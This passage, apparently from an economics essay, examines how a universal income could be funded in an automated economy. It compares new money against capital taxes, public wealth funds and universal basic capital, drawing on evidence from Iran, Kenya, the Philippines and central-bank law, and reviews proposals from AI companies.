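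### Iran's monthly payments

The American checks stopped after a year, so Iran is a better test of what happens when a government pays nearly everyone every month. In December 2010 its government sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity, water and bread, which it had kept very low. It also began paying 455,000 rials a month for each person, about $45 at the official exchange rate. More than 90% of the population signed up. At first the payments equaled more than a quarter of the typical household's income.

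The plan was to fund the payments from the higher prices, like an energy tax with the revenue shared equally. Everyone got the same payment, but rich families used more fuel than poor ones and so lost more from the price increases. Poverty and inequality fell in the first year or so.

But the government had promised households more than the share of the revenue from higher prices that the law set aside for them. It covered the gap partly from the rest of its budget and partly with credit from the central bank. The central bank was also creating a lot of money for a public housing program. In 2012 new sanctions cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half, the rial lost much of its value and output fell. Inflation rose above 30%.

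The payment stayed at 455,000 rials. By 2016 prices had roughly tripled, so it bought about a third of what it had at the start, much like the fixed $25 payment in the example of 100 people. This let the government reduce a cost it couldn't afford without taking the payment away from anyone.

The payments' effect on Iran's inflation cannot be separated from the effects of energy prices, sanctions and the housing program, which also pushed prices up. The payments were not funded mainly with new money. The case is more useful as evidence about politics, because it shows that a universal payment can last for years while inflation takes away most of its value, and that promising a fixed sum does not protect people's standard of living when prices rise.

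### One thousand dollars in rural Kenya

National episodes are hard to interpret because so much else changes at the same time. Experiments avoid that problem because researchers choose at random who gets money. In the largest, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households in western Kenya between 2014 and 2017. Each payment was about three-quarters of what such a household spent in a year.

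*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment designed to measure effects on whole villages. The researchers divided 653 villages into groups of neighbors. In some groups two-thirds of the villages received money, and in others one-third. Within a chosen village, every household with a thatched roof (about one in three) was eligible. The researchers compared areas that received more money with areas that received less to see what happened to people who got nothing.

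In the peak year, the payments equaled about 16% of the chosen villages' GDP. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, though they should have risen a lot if local supply had been fixed. Even in the months with the largest payments, the estimated increase was less than 1%, based on more than 320,000 price quotes for 70 products.

Instead, businesses sold more. Revenue rose by 65% in villages that received money and by 48% in nearby villages that didn't. Households that received nothing were spending 13% more than before a year and a half after the payments began, mainly because they earned more in wages. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar added about $2.50 to local output over 29 months. But this figure has a standard error of about 1.4, so the true effect could be less than a dollar. (One of them, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly, though random assignment leaves little room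 for that to affect the results.)

The gains were also uneven. Most of the extra spending outside the program came from households too well-off to be eligible. In a reanalysis of the data, Michael Wiebe notes that the estimated gain for poor households in villages left out of the program was very small. Landowners may also have gained, as people reported land values 9% to 14% higher, though the difference could be due to chance.

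Egger and colleagues cautiously suggest that villages could produce so much more without more equipment or longer working hours because many businesses had time to spare. The average shop or workshop had fewer than two customers an hour. A mill owner has to buy a whole mill and wait beside it even if only a few people bring grain, so when more people come, the owner can grind more without buying anything except fuel.

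Walker, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Slack and Economic Development*, went back to record how long machines ran and observe what workers were doing. They found the most idle time in very small businesses and remote markets. Their model of the Kenyan economy reproduces much of the experiment, but with a smaller gain of $1.50 per dollar and higher inflation of 1.3%, partly because comparing villages can miss a price increase that affects the whole region. The model also predicts more inflation and less extra output in cities, where businesses are already busier, and a smaller gain per dollar as payments get larger.

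Trade could also explain the stable prices. If a village can buy more rice from the rest of the country, its own farmers don't have to grow more. Kim and VanVuren (2026), in *Slackness, Openness, and the Anatomy of Cash Transfer Multipliers*, point out that local incomes can help distinguish the two explanations. If idle businesses get busier, their owners and workers earn more, but if the goods come from outside, most of the extra income goes to people elsewhere. Incomes rose a lot in Kenya, and Egger and colleagues estimate that outside suppliers received at most a fifth of the spending. Both findings support the spare-capacity explanation.

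One village can buy goods from the rest of Kenya, but if every village gets money at once, they will compete for the same goods. The experiment's payments were less than 0.1% of Kenya's GDP, and donors elsewhere had given up the purchasing power that the recipients gained. A government that created money for the whole country would have no outside donors.

A new GiveDirectly experiment in Malawi may show where the limit lies. It pays about $550 per adult, which in most of the chosen villages is 100% to 150% of a year's local GDP. Kim and VanVuren's model predicts that each dollar will add $1.83 to output, and that prices won't rise much because the villages have so much idle capacity. They made this prediction using only data from before the payments. The model also implies that a given budget does more good if it is spread over more villages, because very large payments to a few eventually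 use up their idle capacity.

### Eggs in the Philippines

A price increase can do serious harm even when the average price is stable. In the Philippines, the government pays poor families with young children if the children attend school and health checks. The payments came to about 23% of recipients' household income. In the villages used to test the program, 65% of households were eligible on average, about twice the share in Kenya.

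*The Unintended Consequences of Cash Transfers* (Kandpal, 2019) reports that overall food prices were only 1.1% higher in villages where many households received money than in villages where few did. Rice and other foods that keep well didn't become more expensive, because traders could bring in more. But the prices of eggs and other perishable foods rose by 5% to 8% on average, and by around 25% where most people were in the program. These foods are hard to transport to remote places, and local farmers couldn't quickly produce enough of them.

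Children in families that received the money grew taller, but children in families just above the poverty line, who got no money and faced higher prices, grew less. Filmer, Friedman and colleagues estimate in *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children* (2023) that the share of these children who were stunted, meaning much too short for their age, rose by 11 percentage points, or about a third. The effects were larger in remote villages and lasted at least two and a half years.

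This effect is surprisingly large for a moderate rise in food prices. It is more believable because it appeared only in children exposed to the program in their first 1,000 days, when poor nutrition does the most lasting damage, and because it was largest where the most families received money. National surveys showed the same pattern in prices as the program expanded.

A universal payment would avoid part of this harm because nobody would be left out. But it would also raise every household's demand at once, and Kandpal warns that large, permanent payments are the most likely to affect prices. An equal payment also wouldn't fully protect people who spend a much larger share of their income than others do on the things that are scarce.

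### Slack ran out, and growth was never fast enough

New money or outside cash raised prices only a little in places where businesses could easily produce more, such as Japan in 1932 and the Kenyan villages. It raised them much more where supply couldn't respond, as happened with eggs in remote Philippine villages and many goods in the US in 2021. Germany and Zimbabwe kept issuing money while output fell. Within about five years, Japan's businesses could no longer easily produce more and prices rose much faster, although the government hadn't changed how it financed its spending.

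It is hard to know in advance how much slack an economy has. Takahashi thought the slack was nearly gone and wanted to cut back, but the army didn't want to. American forecasters disagreed widely in early 2021 about how much more the economy could produce. Even in Kenya, researchers needed years of further fieldwork to explain why prices had stayed so stable.

None of these economies grew nearly as fast as Musk expects an automated one to grow. Japan came closest, at 7.2% a year, but it was recovering from a depression and didn't send people checks. Iran sent nearly everyone a continuing payment, but its economy shrank under sanctions. China between 2000 and 2010 is perhaps a better guide to how much money a fast-growing economy can absorb. Its output grew by about 10% a year and broad money by about 18%, while consumer prices rose by only about 2%. But Chinese banks created most of that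 money by lending, so the government couldn't use it to pay a dividend.

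## Who would decide how much to issue, and what would restrain them?

By 1935 Takahashi could see that his scheme was reaching its limit, but he couldn't make the army accept a smaller budget. A government that paid everyone a monthly income in new money might have the same difficulty with voters. Somebody would have to judge how much money the economy could absorb and have the authority to refuse when people wanted more. For now, most rich countries avoid the problem by making it hard or illegal for a government to get money from its central bank.

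### What the law allows

The European Union has the strictest rule. Article 123 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) prohibits the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks from lending to public bodies or buying debt directly from them. Wolswijk explains in *Prohibition of monetary financing*, a study for the ECB, that gifts count as lending, so the ECB couldn't give a government the money for checks. The ECB may buy government bonds from private investors, as long as this doesn't become a way around the ban.

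The ban probably covers payments straight to citizens too. Peter Praet, then a member of the ECB's executive board, said in 2015 that parliaments would have to decide who got how much, and that the ECB would then be financing governments. The writer and investor Eric Lonergan has suggested a workaround in which the ECB gives banks interest-free loans with no repayment date, and the banks pass the money on to every adult. *Dealing with the next downturn* (Bartsch, Boivin and colleagues, 2019) lists this as an option that would need approval from two-thirds of the ECB's Governing Council. Wolswijk thinks most, if not all, such proposals conflict with the treaty, which every member country would have to agree to change.

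The American rule is weaker. The Federal Reserve's *Section 14. Open-Market Operations* lets the Fed buy Treasury debt "only in the open market", meaning from investors. Congress introduced this restriction in 1935 and allowed exceptions between the Second World War and 1981. The original reason for the restriction is unclear. Marriner Eccles, the Fed's chair in the 1940s, suggested that Congress wanted to prevent chronic deficits. The New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2014) finds this implausible, because Congress did not limit how much Treasury debt the Fed could buy from investors.

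The real constraint on the Treasury is that the Fed can decline to buy its bonds, since buying a bond from an investor soon after the Treasury sells it has much the same effect as buying it directly from the Treasury.

Britain's government can borrow directly from the Bank of England through an overdraft called the Ways and Means facility, which the EU let it keep as an exception. In 2020 the Treasury and the Bank agreed to lift the overdraft's limit temporarily, though the Treasury never used the extra room. Article 123 stopped applying to Britain at the end of that year. British law also lets the Treasury give the Bank orders on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, if Parliament approves. A British government with a solid majority could therefore pay for checks with new money more easily than a German one could.

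### Why governments gave up this power

The main worry is fiscal dominance, in which the government's need for funds determines how much money the central bank creates, rather than the inflation target. Suppose a government has $10 trillion of debt that it must refinance every few months, and the central bank wants to raise interest rates from 3% to 6% to stop inflation. The government's interest bill would soon rise by $300 billion a year. If it won't raise taxes or cut spending to pay this, it has a strong reason to press the central bank to keep rates at 3%.

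Wolswijk describes a 2026 model by Kase and co-authors in which a limit on government debt also caps interest rates. As the debt nears its limit, people expect the central bank to focus less on inflation, so prices start rising faster even before the bank does so. Money-financed checks could bring a government to this point quickly, since the interest on reserves rises the day the central bank raises its rate.

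Countries with independent central banks have generally had less inflation. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and more than 7% in Italy, New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment. But this correlation doesn't prove that independence caused the low inflation. The economist Adam Posen argued that countries where powerful groups such as banks strongly oppose inflation tend to get both an independent central bank and low inflation.

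Cases of political interference are more convincing. President Richard Nixon pressed the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, for easier money before the 1972 election. Using records of presidents' contacts with Fed officials, the economist Thomas Drechsel estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, eventually raises prices by roughly 7% without raising output. In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan wanted lower interest rates and removed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. The central bank was still cutting rates in October 2022, when inflation reached 85%.

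Critics on the left and the right think Europe's ban restrains governments less than it seems to. The MMT economist Bill Mitchell argues in *ECB research paper continues to deny that bond buying programmes essentially funded…* that the ECB essentially funded governments by buying their bonds from investors. *Growth or Bust* (2026), from the Martens Centre, a center-right think tank, accepts that the formal ban still stands but argues that the purchases weakened market discipline for highly indebted countries.

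*Interest rates, not the money supply* (Orphal et al., 2022) argues against the theory behind the ban, which it traces to Sargent and Wallace, on the grounds that central banks now consider that monetarist view outdated. Central banks do now steer interest rates, but fiscal dominance doesn't depend on the older view. In the $10 trillion example, the pressure on the central bank comes entirely through interest rates.

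### Separating the amount from the use

Several economists have looked for ways to allow some monetary financing without letting politicians choose the amount. In *What tools does the Fed have left?* (Brookings, 2016), Ben Bernanke proposed that Congress create a special Treasury account at the Fed. Only the Fed's interest-rate committee could put money in it, perhaps up to a fixed limit, and only when the economy needed extra spending to meet the Fed's goals for employment and inflation. Congress would then decide whether to use the money for tax rebates, public works or something else. If Congress didn't use it within a set time, the Fed could take it back.

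Bernanke worried that Congress, if it decided alone, might use new money when the economy didn't need help. He also rejected letting the Fed hand out money on its own. That would be illegal for central banks almost everywhere, and he thought elected legislators should approve what are in effect tax rebates.

Bartsch and colleagues, a team at the investment company BlackRock that included three former senior central bankers, added a rule for when to stop. Their standing emergency fiscal facility would open only when the central bank couldn't cut interest rates further and expected to miss its inflation target by a lot. The central bank would decide how much the government needed to spend to bring prices back to target, and would hold bond yields at zero during the spending. It would announce in advance when the facility would close.

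The facility could make up for years when inflation was below target. If the target is 2% and prices have risen by only 1% a year for five years, prices are about 5% lower than they would have been on target, and the facility could stay open until they caught up. But Bartsch and colleagues admit that central banks have little experience of using helicopter money to produce just enough inflation.

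The economist Martin Eichenbaum, writing for the C.D. Howe Institute (2020), wanted unelected officials to have less discretion. He preferred to change the laws on government spending and taxes in advance, so that government help would increase when interest rates could fall no further. Politicians would find such a rule harder to abuse, but somebody would still have to choose what triggers the payments. Rising unemployment, an obvious choice, could be a misleading trigger in an automated economy, as it could under Lerner's rule.

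These schemes are for slumps, so they wouldn't pay for a universal income today. ABC News' *Trump says Federal Reserve chair Warsh reached out to praise economic growth* (2026) reports that the Fed's interest rate is about 3.9%. Prices excluding food and energy rose by 3.3% in the year to September. Neither Bernanke's account nor the BlackRock facility would open with rates that far above zero and inflation above target.

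### The money-creation committee and the Swiss vote

Campaigners for sovereign money want the state to issue money in good years as well. Positive Money, a British group, has proposed an independent money-creation committee that would regularly decide how much new money could be created without pushing inflation above its target. The government would choose whether to spend the money on public services, use it to cut taxes or pay it to citizens. Because banks could no longer create deposits by lending, the committee would control nearly all the growth in broad money.

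The committee would also have to predict how much money people would want to hold. A US committee that assumed constant velocity (the rate at which money changes hands) during the pandemic would have made a large mistake.

About 76% of Swiss voters rejected a version of this reform in June 2018, and it lost in every canton. The *Vollgeld* (sovereign money) initiative would have given the Swiss National Bank the sole power to create money, including the money in people's current accounts. The bank would have issued new money without debt, by giving it to the federal government, the cantons or citizens.

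The Swiss government and the National Bank both opposed the initiative. The bank warned that politicians would press it for money, and that it would have trouble withdrawing money it had given away because it would have no matching assets to sell. Only about a third of eligible voters took part, and the initiative combined the payments with an untested reform of banking, so it is hard to tell from the result what the Swiss think of money-financed checks alone. But two years earlier, 77% of those who voted had rejected a basic income.

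### When the check is most people's income

Separating the decision about how much money to issue from the decision about how to use it works only while the legislature has a choice about the use. If the law already promises everyone an equal share of the new money, whoever sets the amount also sets how much income each person gets from it. A committee with an inflation target would then sometimes have to cut that income just as prices were rising.

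Suppose an economy is producing all it can, prices are stable, and everyone gets $1,000 a month in new money. Then drought and power shortages reduce output by 6%. The central bank wants to keep inflation at 2%. For simplicity, assume people spend their whole check and all other spending stays the same in dollars.

| Checks' share of spending before the shortage | Response | Monthly check | Inflation | Change in what checks buy | Change in what other spending buys |
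|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Leave the check alone | $1,000 | 6.4% | −6% | −6% |
| 10% | Raise it with prices | $1,071 | 7.1% | 0 | −7% |
| 10% | Cut it to meet the target | $588 | 2% | −42% | −2% |
| 60% | Raise it with prices | $1,176 | 17.6% | 0 | −15% |
| 60% | Cut it to meet the target | $931 | 2% | −9% | −2% |

In the case where checks make up 10% of spending, people spent $100 on 100 units before the shortage, and $10 of that came from checks. With only 94 units now available, total spending has to fall to $95.88 to keep the price at $1.02. Other spending is still $90, which leaves $5.88 for the checks, so a $1,000 check falls to $588. People who live on the checks lose 42% of their purchasing power, although output fell by only 6%, because the checks are the only spending that the committee controls.

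When checks make up 60% of spending, a much smaller cut is enough. But most people then have little else to live on, and they still lose more than the economy as a whole.

If the checks rise with prices, recipients keep their purchasing power, but everyone else has to absorb the whole shortage, and that takes higher inflation. If wages, rents and profits also rose automatically with prices, no increase in prices could reduce spending to what the economy could supply.

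The check could instead stay the same if the central bank raised interest rates to make firms and owners spend less. But then the promise to recipients would determine how much money the government issued, regardless of inflation, which is close to fiscal dominance.

One compromise would guarantee part of the check and let the committee vary the rest. If half the check were a variable bonus, the committee would have to cut that bonus by more than four-fifths in the 10% case and eliminate it in a somewhat larger shortage.

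Voters would probably push for larger checks. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker halved it to about $1,000 because oil revenue had collapsed. Two years later, Mike Dunleavy won the governorship on a promise to restore the full dividend and repay what residents had missed. The legislature mostly refused, partly to protect the state's savings. A national government with a compliant central bank would have a harder time explaining why it couldn't pay more.

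### How independent is the Fed now?

A central bank can resist this kind of pressure more easily if politicians can't fire its leaders. On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court held that presidents may fire the heads of independent agencies at will, but it made an exception for the Fed. The justices let Lisa Cook remain a governor while she fights President Trump's attempt to remove her over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*). *Supreme Court blocks Trump's bid to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the ruling was 5–4 and that the dispute over the president's power is far from settled.

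The Fed has so far acted independently. ABC News' *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation* (2026) reports that Warsh, whom Trump chose as chair, said in July that the Fed would remain independent and bring inflation down. In September the Fed raised interest rates for the first time in three years, although Trump wanted a cut. Investors expect another increase in December. Trump has admitted calling Warsh before rate decisions, but he blames the rest of the rate-setting committee for the increase. Jerome Powell, the previous chair, has stayed on the Fed's board, which prevents Trump from filling his seat.

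Warsh has also called for a new agreement between the Fed and the Treasury. In the 1940s the Fed held down the interest rate on government debt, until an accord in 1951 ended that arrangement. Brookings' *What is the Treasury-Fed Accord of 1951 and why is it important?* notes that neither Warsh nor Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has specified what a new accord would mean in practice.

The economist Tim Duy worries that the Fed-Treasury accord Warsh has called for could become a framework for yield-curve control, in which a central bank buys as many bonds as it takes to hold down longer-term interest rates. National Mortgage News' *Warsh call for Fed-Treasury accord stirs debate in $30 trillion bond market* reports his concern, along with Trump's view that the Fed should consider the government's debt costs, now about $1 trillion a year. An accord used that way would move the US toward fiscal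 dominance even before the government made any money-financed payments to the public.

### People can stop using the money

If officials gave in to every demand for larger checks, people could still hold less of the government's money, which would limit how much the government could raise by issuing more. They could switch to foreign money, which economists call currency substitution, or buy gold, property or other real assets.

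Suppose a government wants to raise 2% of GDP by issuing money, the economy grows by 2% a year, and people hold money worth 20% of GDP. By the seigniorage formula, this takes 8% inflation. If people then decide to hold money worth 10% of GDP, raising the same revenue takes 18% inflation. If output and the money stock stay the same, prices also double at the start, as people try to spend the money they no longer want to hold.

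Trust in a currency can take a long time to return. Bolivia ended its hyperinflation in 1985, but in the late 1990s people there still kept more than four-fifths of their bank deposits in dollars.

Stablecoins make it easier to move money out of a currency. They are digital tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. People in countries with high inflation used to need a foreign bank account or banknotes to save in dollars, but now they may need only a phone.

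The US government is encouraging this. Under the GENIUS Act of 2025, issuers must back each dollar of stablecoins with a dollar of safe assets, such as bank deposits or short-term Treasury debt, and they may not pay holders interest. In October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its main rule under the act. In its announcement, carried in Traders Magazine's *US Office Of The Comptroller Of The Currency Finalizes Rule to Implement* (2026), the OCC praised the act for cementing the US as "the crypto capital of the world".

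The rule covers reserves, redemption and risk management, and it applies to foreign issuers as well as American banks. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the rule and the act take effect on January 18, 2027, with separate rules on money laundering and sanctions to follow. The EU is more cautious, and its rules have been in force since 2024. They also ban interest on stablecoins, and require issuers of foreign-currency coins to stop issuing more if people in the EU use those coins too widely for payments.

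For the US, dollar stablecoins make borrowing easier but reduce the revenue from creating money. When someone swaps a $100 bill for stablecoins, the issuer can put the $100 into Treasury debt. The government gains another lender, but the government pays interest on that debt and paid none on the banknote. If stablecoins replaced half of all cash, the revenue from issuing cash would fall by half. Even with the economy growing at 30% a year, that revenue would be enough to pay each adult only about $115 a month, instead of $230.

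A dollar stablecoin loses purchasing power as fast as the dollar does, so it wouldn't protect Americans from inflation. They would have to buy foreign money, shares, gold or land, and a government could try to stop them. Argentina restricted purchases of dollars from 2019 to 2025, but people bought them on a parallel market, at times for about twice the official price. Governments can also support demand for their currency by requiring people to pay taxes in it. A government that replaced taxes with new money would give people one less reason to hold its currency.

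## What can taxes and public ownership do that new money cannot?

New money takes purchasing power from people who hold money, and the owners of the machines don't have to hold much of it. Taxes and public ownership can reach the owners' income directly. To compare the methods, suppose a government wants to share out 20% of GDP equally every year. In the US that is about $6.2 trillion, or $1,900 a month for each adult. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) calculate in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that even $15,000 a year for each person would cost more than $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as the federal government spends on everything except defense and interest.

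In the economy of 100 people, the payment is worth 20 of the 100 units of output. Without it, the ten owners receive 90 units and the other 90 people share the remaining 10.

| Funding | Who gives up purchasing power | Does the payment keep up with output? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| New money alone | People who hold money | Only if the state keeps issuing more | People hold less money and inflation speeds up |
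| New money, then a tax | Holders of money at first, then taxpayers | Yes, if the tax does | The government never collects the tax |
| Capital tax | Owners of capital | Yes, at a fixed rate on capital income | Owners avoid the tax, move capital abroad, invest less or get the tax repealed |
| Public fund that owns shares | Whoever gave up the shares or paid for them | Yes, if the fund reinvests enough | The fund invests badly or politicians misuse it |
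| Universal basic capital (UBC) | The same people as for a public fund | Yes, if people keep their shares | People sell their shares or invest badly |

### Spending first and taxing later

A government could create the money first and raise taxes later, once spending was at risk of exceeding output, as Lerner and Widerquist suggest. The accounts would end up the same as with an ordinary tax-funded payment. Once the government has created $1,000 for a check, taxed someone else $1,000 and repaid the Fed, total deposits and reserves are back where they started. The recipient has $1,000 more and the taxpayer has $1,000 less.

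In between, the result depends on how late the tax is. Suppose the state in the 100-person economy creates $25 every round for equal checks, and taxes the owners $25 one round later. In the first round there is no tax, so the price rises from $1 to $1.25 and the non-owners get 26 units. From the second round on, the tax removes as much money as the checks add, so the price stays at $1.25 and the non-owners get 28 units, the same as they would get from a tax on the owners alone. The inflation tax pays for the first check, and the tax on owners pays for the later ones. If the state instead taxed everyone's income at the same rate, the non-owners would stay at 26 units.

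Once taxes start, the choice of tax determines who pays. The tax also has to reduce spending, which is harder than collecting revenue. If the owners would have left half of the taxed money in the bank, a $25 tax cuts their spending by only $12.50, and prices keep rising. A growing economy absorbs some new money, so the government could leave a little untaxed, but at 2% growth this amount is only about 0.4% of GDP a year in base money.

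The political risk is that the legislature has to approve the tax after people are used to getting checks without it. Iran's government also promised more than its revenue could cover.

### Taxing capital

A tax on capital income has a much larger base than the inflation tax. If owners of capital receive 40% of national income, roughly their share in the US today, paying out 20% of GDP would take half of all capital income, on top of existing taxes. If automation raised their share to 80%, the same payments would take a quarter. The tax would therefore become easier to collect as more people came to need the payments.

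Growth alone wouldn't raise enough money, because the US taxes capital lightly. In the most disruptive of four scenarios that Dynan and colleagues examine, AI makes the economy 35% larger after 30 years and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. They assume the government collects about 15% of that income, which leaves federal debt below official projections by 49% of GDP. If the same households earned the extra income partly as wages, the government would collect about 26% of it, and debt would be below projections by 94% of GDP.

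Higher rates would encourage owners to invest less or move their capital abroad. In the 100-person economy, a tax of about 22% on the owners' income raises $20. If a quarter of the machines moved abroad, the same rate would raise only $15. Countries that agreed on a common rate could prevent some of these moves. Bastani and colleagues point out that income paid to foreign owners also escapes a country's consumption tax, as well as its capital tax if the country taxes only residents.

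Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue as AI displaces workers. Owners pay these taxes when they spend their income, and the taxes don't discourage them from investing it. But owners pay nothing on the income they reinvest. An owner who earns $9, spends $3 and puts $6 into new machines would pay 60 cents at a 20% rate. If the rich used most of their income to build data centers, a consumption tax would raise little from them.

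This would matter even more if autonomous AI systems produced most of the output and used a growing share of it themselves. Korinek and Lockwood think governments would then have to tax the AI systems. They compare choosing the tax rate to deciding how much of a growing resource to harvest, because taking more today leaves less to grow for later. In a simple version, people who value next year's consumption at 97% of this year's would take 3% a year, however productive the systems were.

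Another possible tax is a surcharge on AI usage, collected at the point of sale, which Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose in *Token Taxes*. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure usage.) Growiec and colleagues think this could reduce inequality for a while but would eventually raise very little, because they expect AI software to become so abundant that its share of income shrinks toward zero. They also review a plan to sell permits for building robots and computing capacity and distribute the proceeds to citizens. This charge would be harder to evade because companies would have to pay before they built anything.

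### Owning shares

If the state owned two-ninths of the machines in the example, it would receive $20 a round, the same as the 22% tax raises. Dynan and colleagues argue that ownership would be harder to avoid. Suppose a company earns $100 and uses accounting methods to report $60 of it in a tax haven. A 20% tax on the remaining $40 raises $8, but a shareholder who owns a fifth of the company still has a claim to $20 of the full profit.

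Public ownership may also be harder to reverse than a tax. Congress can cut a tax rate by a narrow majority, and lower taxes on capital have been the central economic goal of American conservatives since Ronald Reagan, according to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026). Dynan and colleagues expect that giving up publicly owned shares would face larger political and legal obstacles.

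The main difficulty is getting enough shares. Suppose shares return 5% a year after inflation and the economy grows by 2%. A fund could then pay out only about 3% a year, because it would have to reinvest the rest for its payments to keep up with output. Paying out 20% of GDP a year would require a fund worth nearly seven times GDP, or more than $200 trillion. If the government bought shares worth 2% of GDP each year and reinvested all the returns, building that fund would take more than 80 years. Automation could make such a fund more realistic by raising profits, because the same shares would then pay more relative to GDP.

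The government would also have to pay for the shares. If it used taxes, taxpayers would give up purchasing power long before the fund paid them much. If it borrowed, the fund would gain only the difference between the return on the shares and the interest on the debt, and taxpayers would have to cover any losses. Buying shares with new reserves would be much like borrowing, since the central bank would normally pay interest on the reserves. The new money would go first to the people selling the shares, who are mostly rich.

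Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take the shares instead of buying them. His June 2026 bill would make the largest AI companies hand over half of their stock in a one-time tax. Existing shareholders would bear the cost. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his Senate office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, and that paying out 5% a year would give every person just over $1,000 a year. This is about 1.1% of GDP, so paying out 20% of GDP would take almost 18 times as much money.

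Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the tax would cover companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate their AI operations within 90 days. Including data centers and robots seems wise if Growiec and colleagues are right that income will move from software to hardware.

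The promised dividend is harder to defend. Cameron (2026), in the blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that technology companies reinvest most of their profits and pay dividends of about a tenth of the 5% that Sanders promises. The fund would therefore have to sell about 4.5% of its shares each year, which would reduce its stake from 50% to about 32% in ten years. It would also lose votes, which Sanders wants a public commission to use to control the companies, so Cameron thinks the fund can't both pay people and keep its influence. This is a little too strong, because a company could pay the fund by buying back shares without reducing the fund's percentage stake, although AI companies currently want their cash for data centers. Cameron also expects the companies to lose value if the government takes half of each and says it wants to be able to slow AI down.

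Leddy also quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who objects that the government can't be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. And if everyone's income depended on AI profits, voters might resist restrictions on a profitable but dangerous product.

### Giving everyone capital of their own

UBC would put the shares in people's own accounts. In the 100-person economy, dividing two-ninths of the machines equally would give each person 20 cents a round, and the non-owners would have 28 units. If the account paid out 3% a year, an adult would need about $765,000 of shares to receive $1,900 a month at today's US prices.

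Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude AI models, wants to extend the investment accounts that the US government has begun to open for newborns. It would first add young workers and people whose jobs are most exposed to AI, and eventually all working-age adults. It suggests funding the accounts partly with shares in AI companies. But the accounts would take a long time to grow. At 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 would grow to about $4,300 in 30 years, enough to pay out only $130 a year. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts can't replace the income of people who lose their jobs soon.

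People could also sell their shares. Growiec and colleagues would prohibit this, since wealthy investors might otherwise buy them and inequality would return. Anthropic would let people withdraw money for retraining or moving. Dynan and colleagues describe a compromise in which people could redeem their claims only at a certain age or after specified life events. Stricter rules protect the payments better but make the shares feel less like people's own property.

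A government could instead give people cash and let them decide whether to buy shares. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, give several reasons why it might not do this. People may save too little because they are used to living on wages. If a few people own nearly everything, they may have too much political power, so spreading ownership could protect even those who would rather have cash. One large public investor might also be able to invest in private companies that small savers can't.

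### What are AI companies and politicians proposing?

Musk is unusual in naming new money as a source of funding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential* paying for a UBI with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. He also mentions universal capital accounts. He writes that fast growth "should create the tax base for shared prosperity", but in the scenario above, most of the gains could escape taxation if rates on capital stay low.

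Anthropic comes closest to recommending that governments spend first and tax later. It says deficits are a suitable way to fund support for workers if unemployment rises suddenly. If the jobs don't come back, it wants permanent sources of revenue, perhaps including taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use. It says it isn't ready to recommend specific policies for that case.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) also presents its ideas as a starting point for discussion. One is a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses and pay the returns to citizens. Fortune (2026) reports that AI companies would provide part of the fund's initial capital, but The Decoder notes that the proposal leaves governments and companies to work out the financing. OpenAI also suggests higher taxes on capital gains and AI profits, and new taxes related to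 automated labor. According to Knight's *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone are enough and prefers to give people a stake in AI or a share of its computing power.

Two publications from Google DeepMind are titled *Economic Policy for AGI* (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can). Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies by how they affect people's welfare and control over their lives, whether they are feasible, and whether they would work in different futures. The other publication compares 24 policies and recommends building on a negative income tax. Under such a tax, the government might pay $12,000 a year to someone with no income and reduce the payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned, so that it reached zero at $24,000. This costs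 much less than sending everyone $12,000, but other taxpayers still have to fund it.

The funding sources named in all these plans are taxes, company shares and, for emergencies, borrowing.

### Who would control the capital?

Trammell and Ho set aside how governments raise the money and argue that these schemes differ mainly in how much control over capital they give citizens. With a UBI, people's only control is voting for politicians who tax and regulate the companies. With a public fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder and receive dividends wherever the companies move. With UBC, people can vote their own shares and receive the dividends themselves. They also imagine giving people switches that could shut down some of the machines, much as workers can stop production by striking.

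A common worry is that a UBI depends on continued political goodwill. Democracy and the welfare state grew when the rich needed workers, and workers could strike if politicians ignored them. Once machines do all the work, a strike has no effect, and governments might eventually stop the payments.

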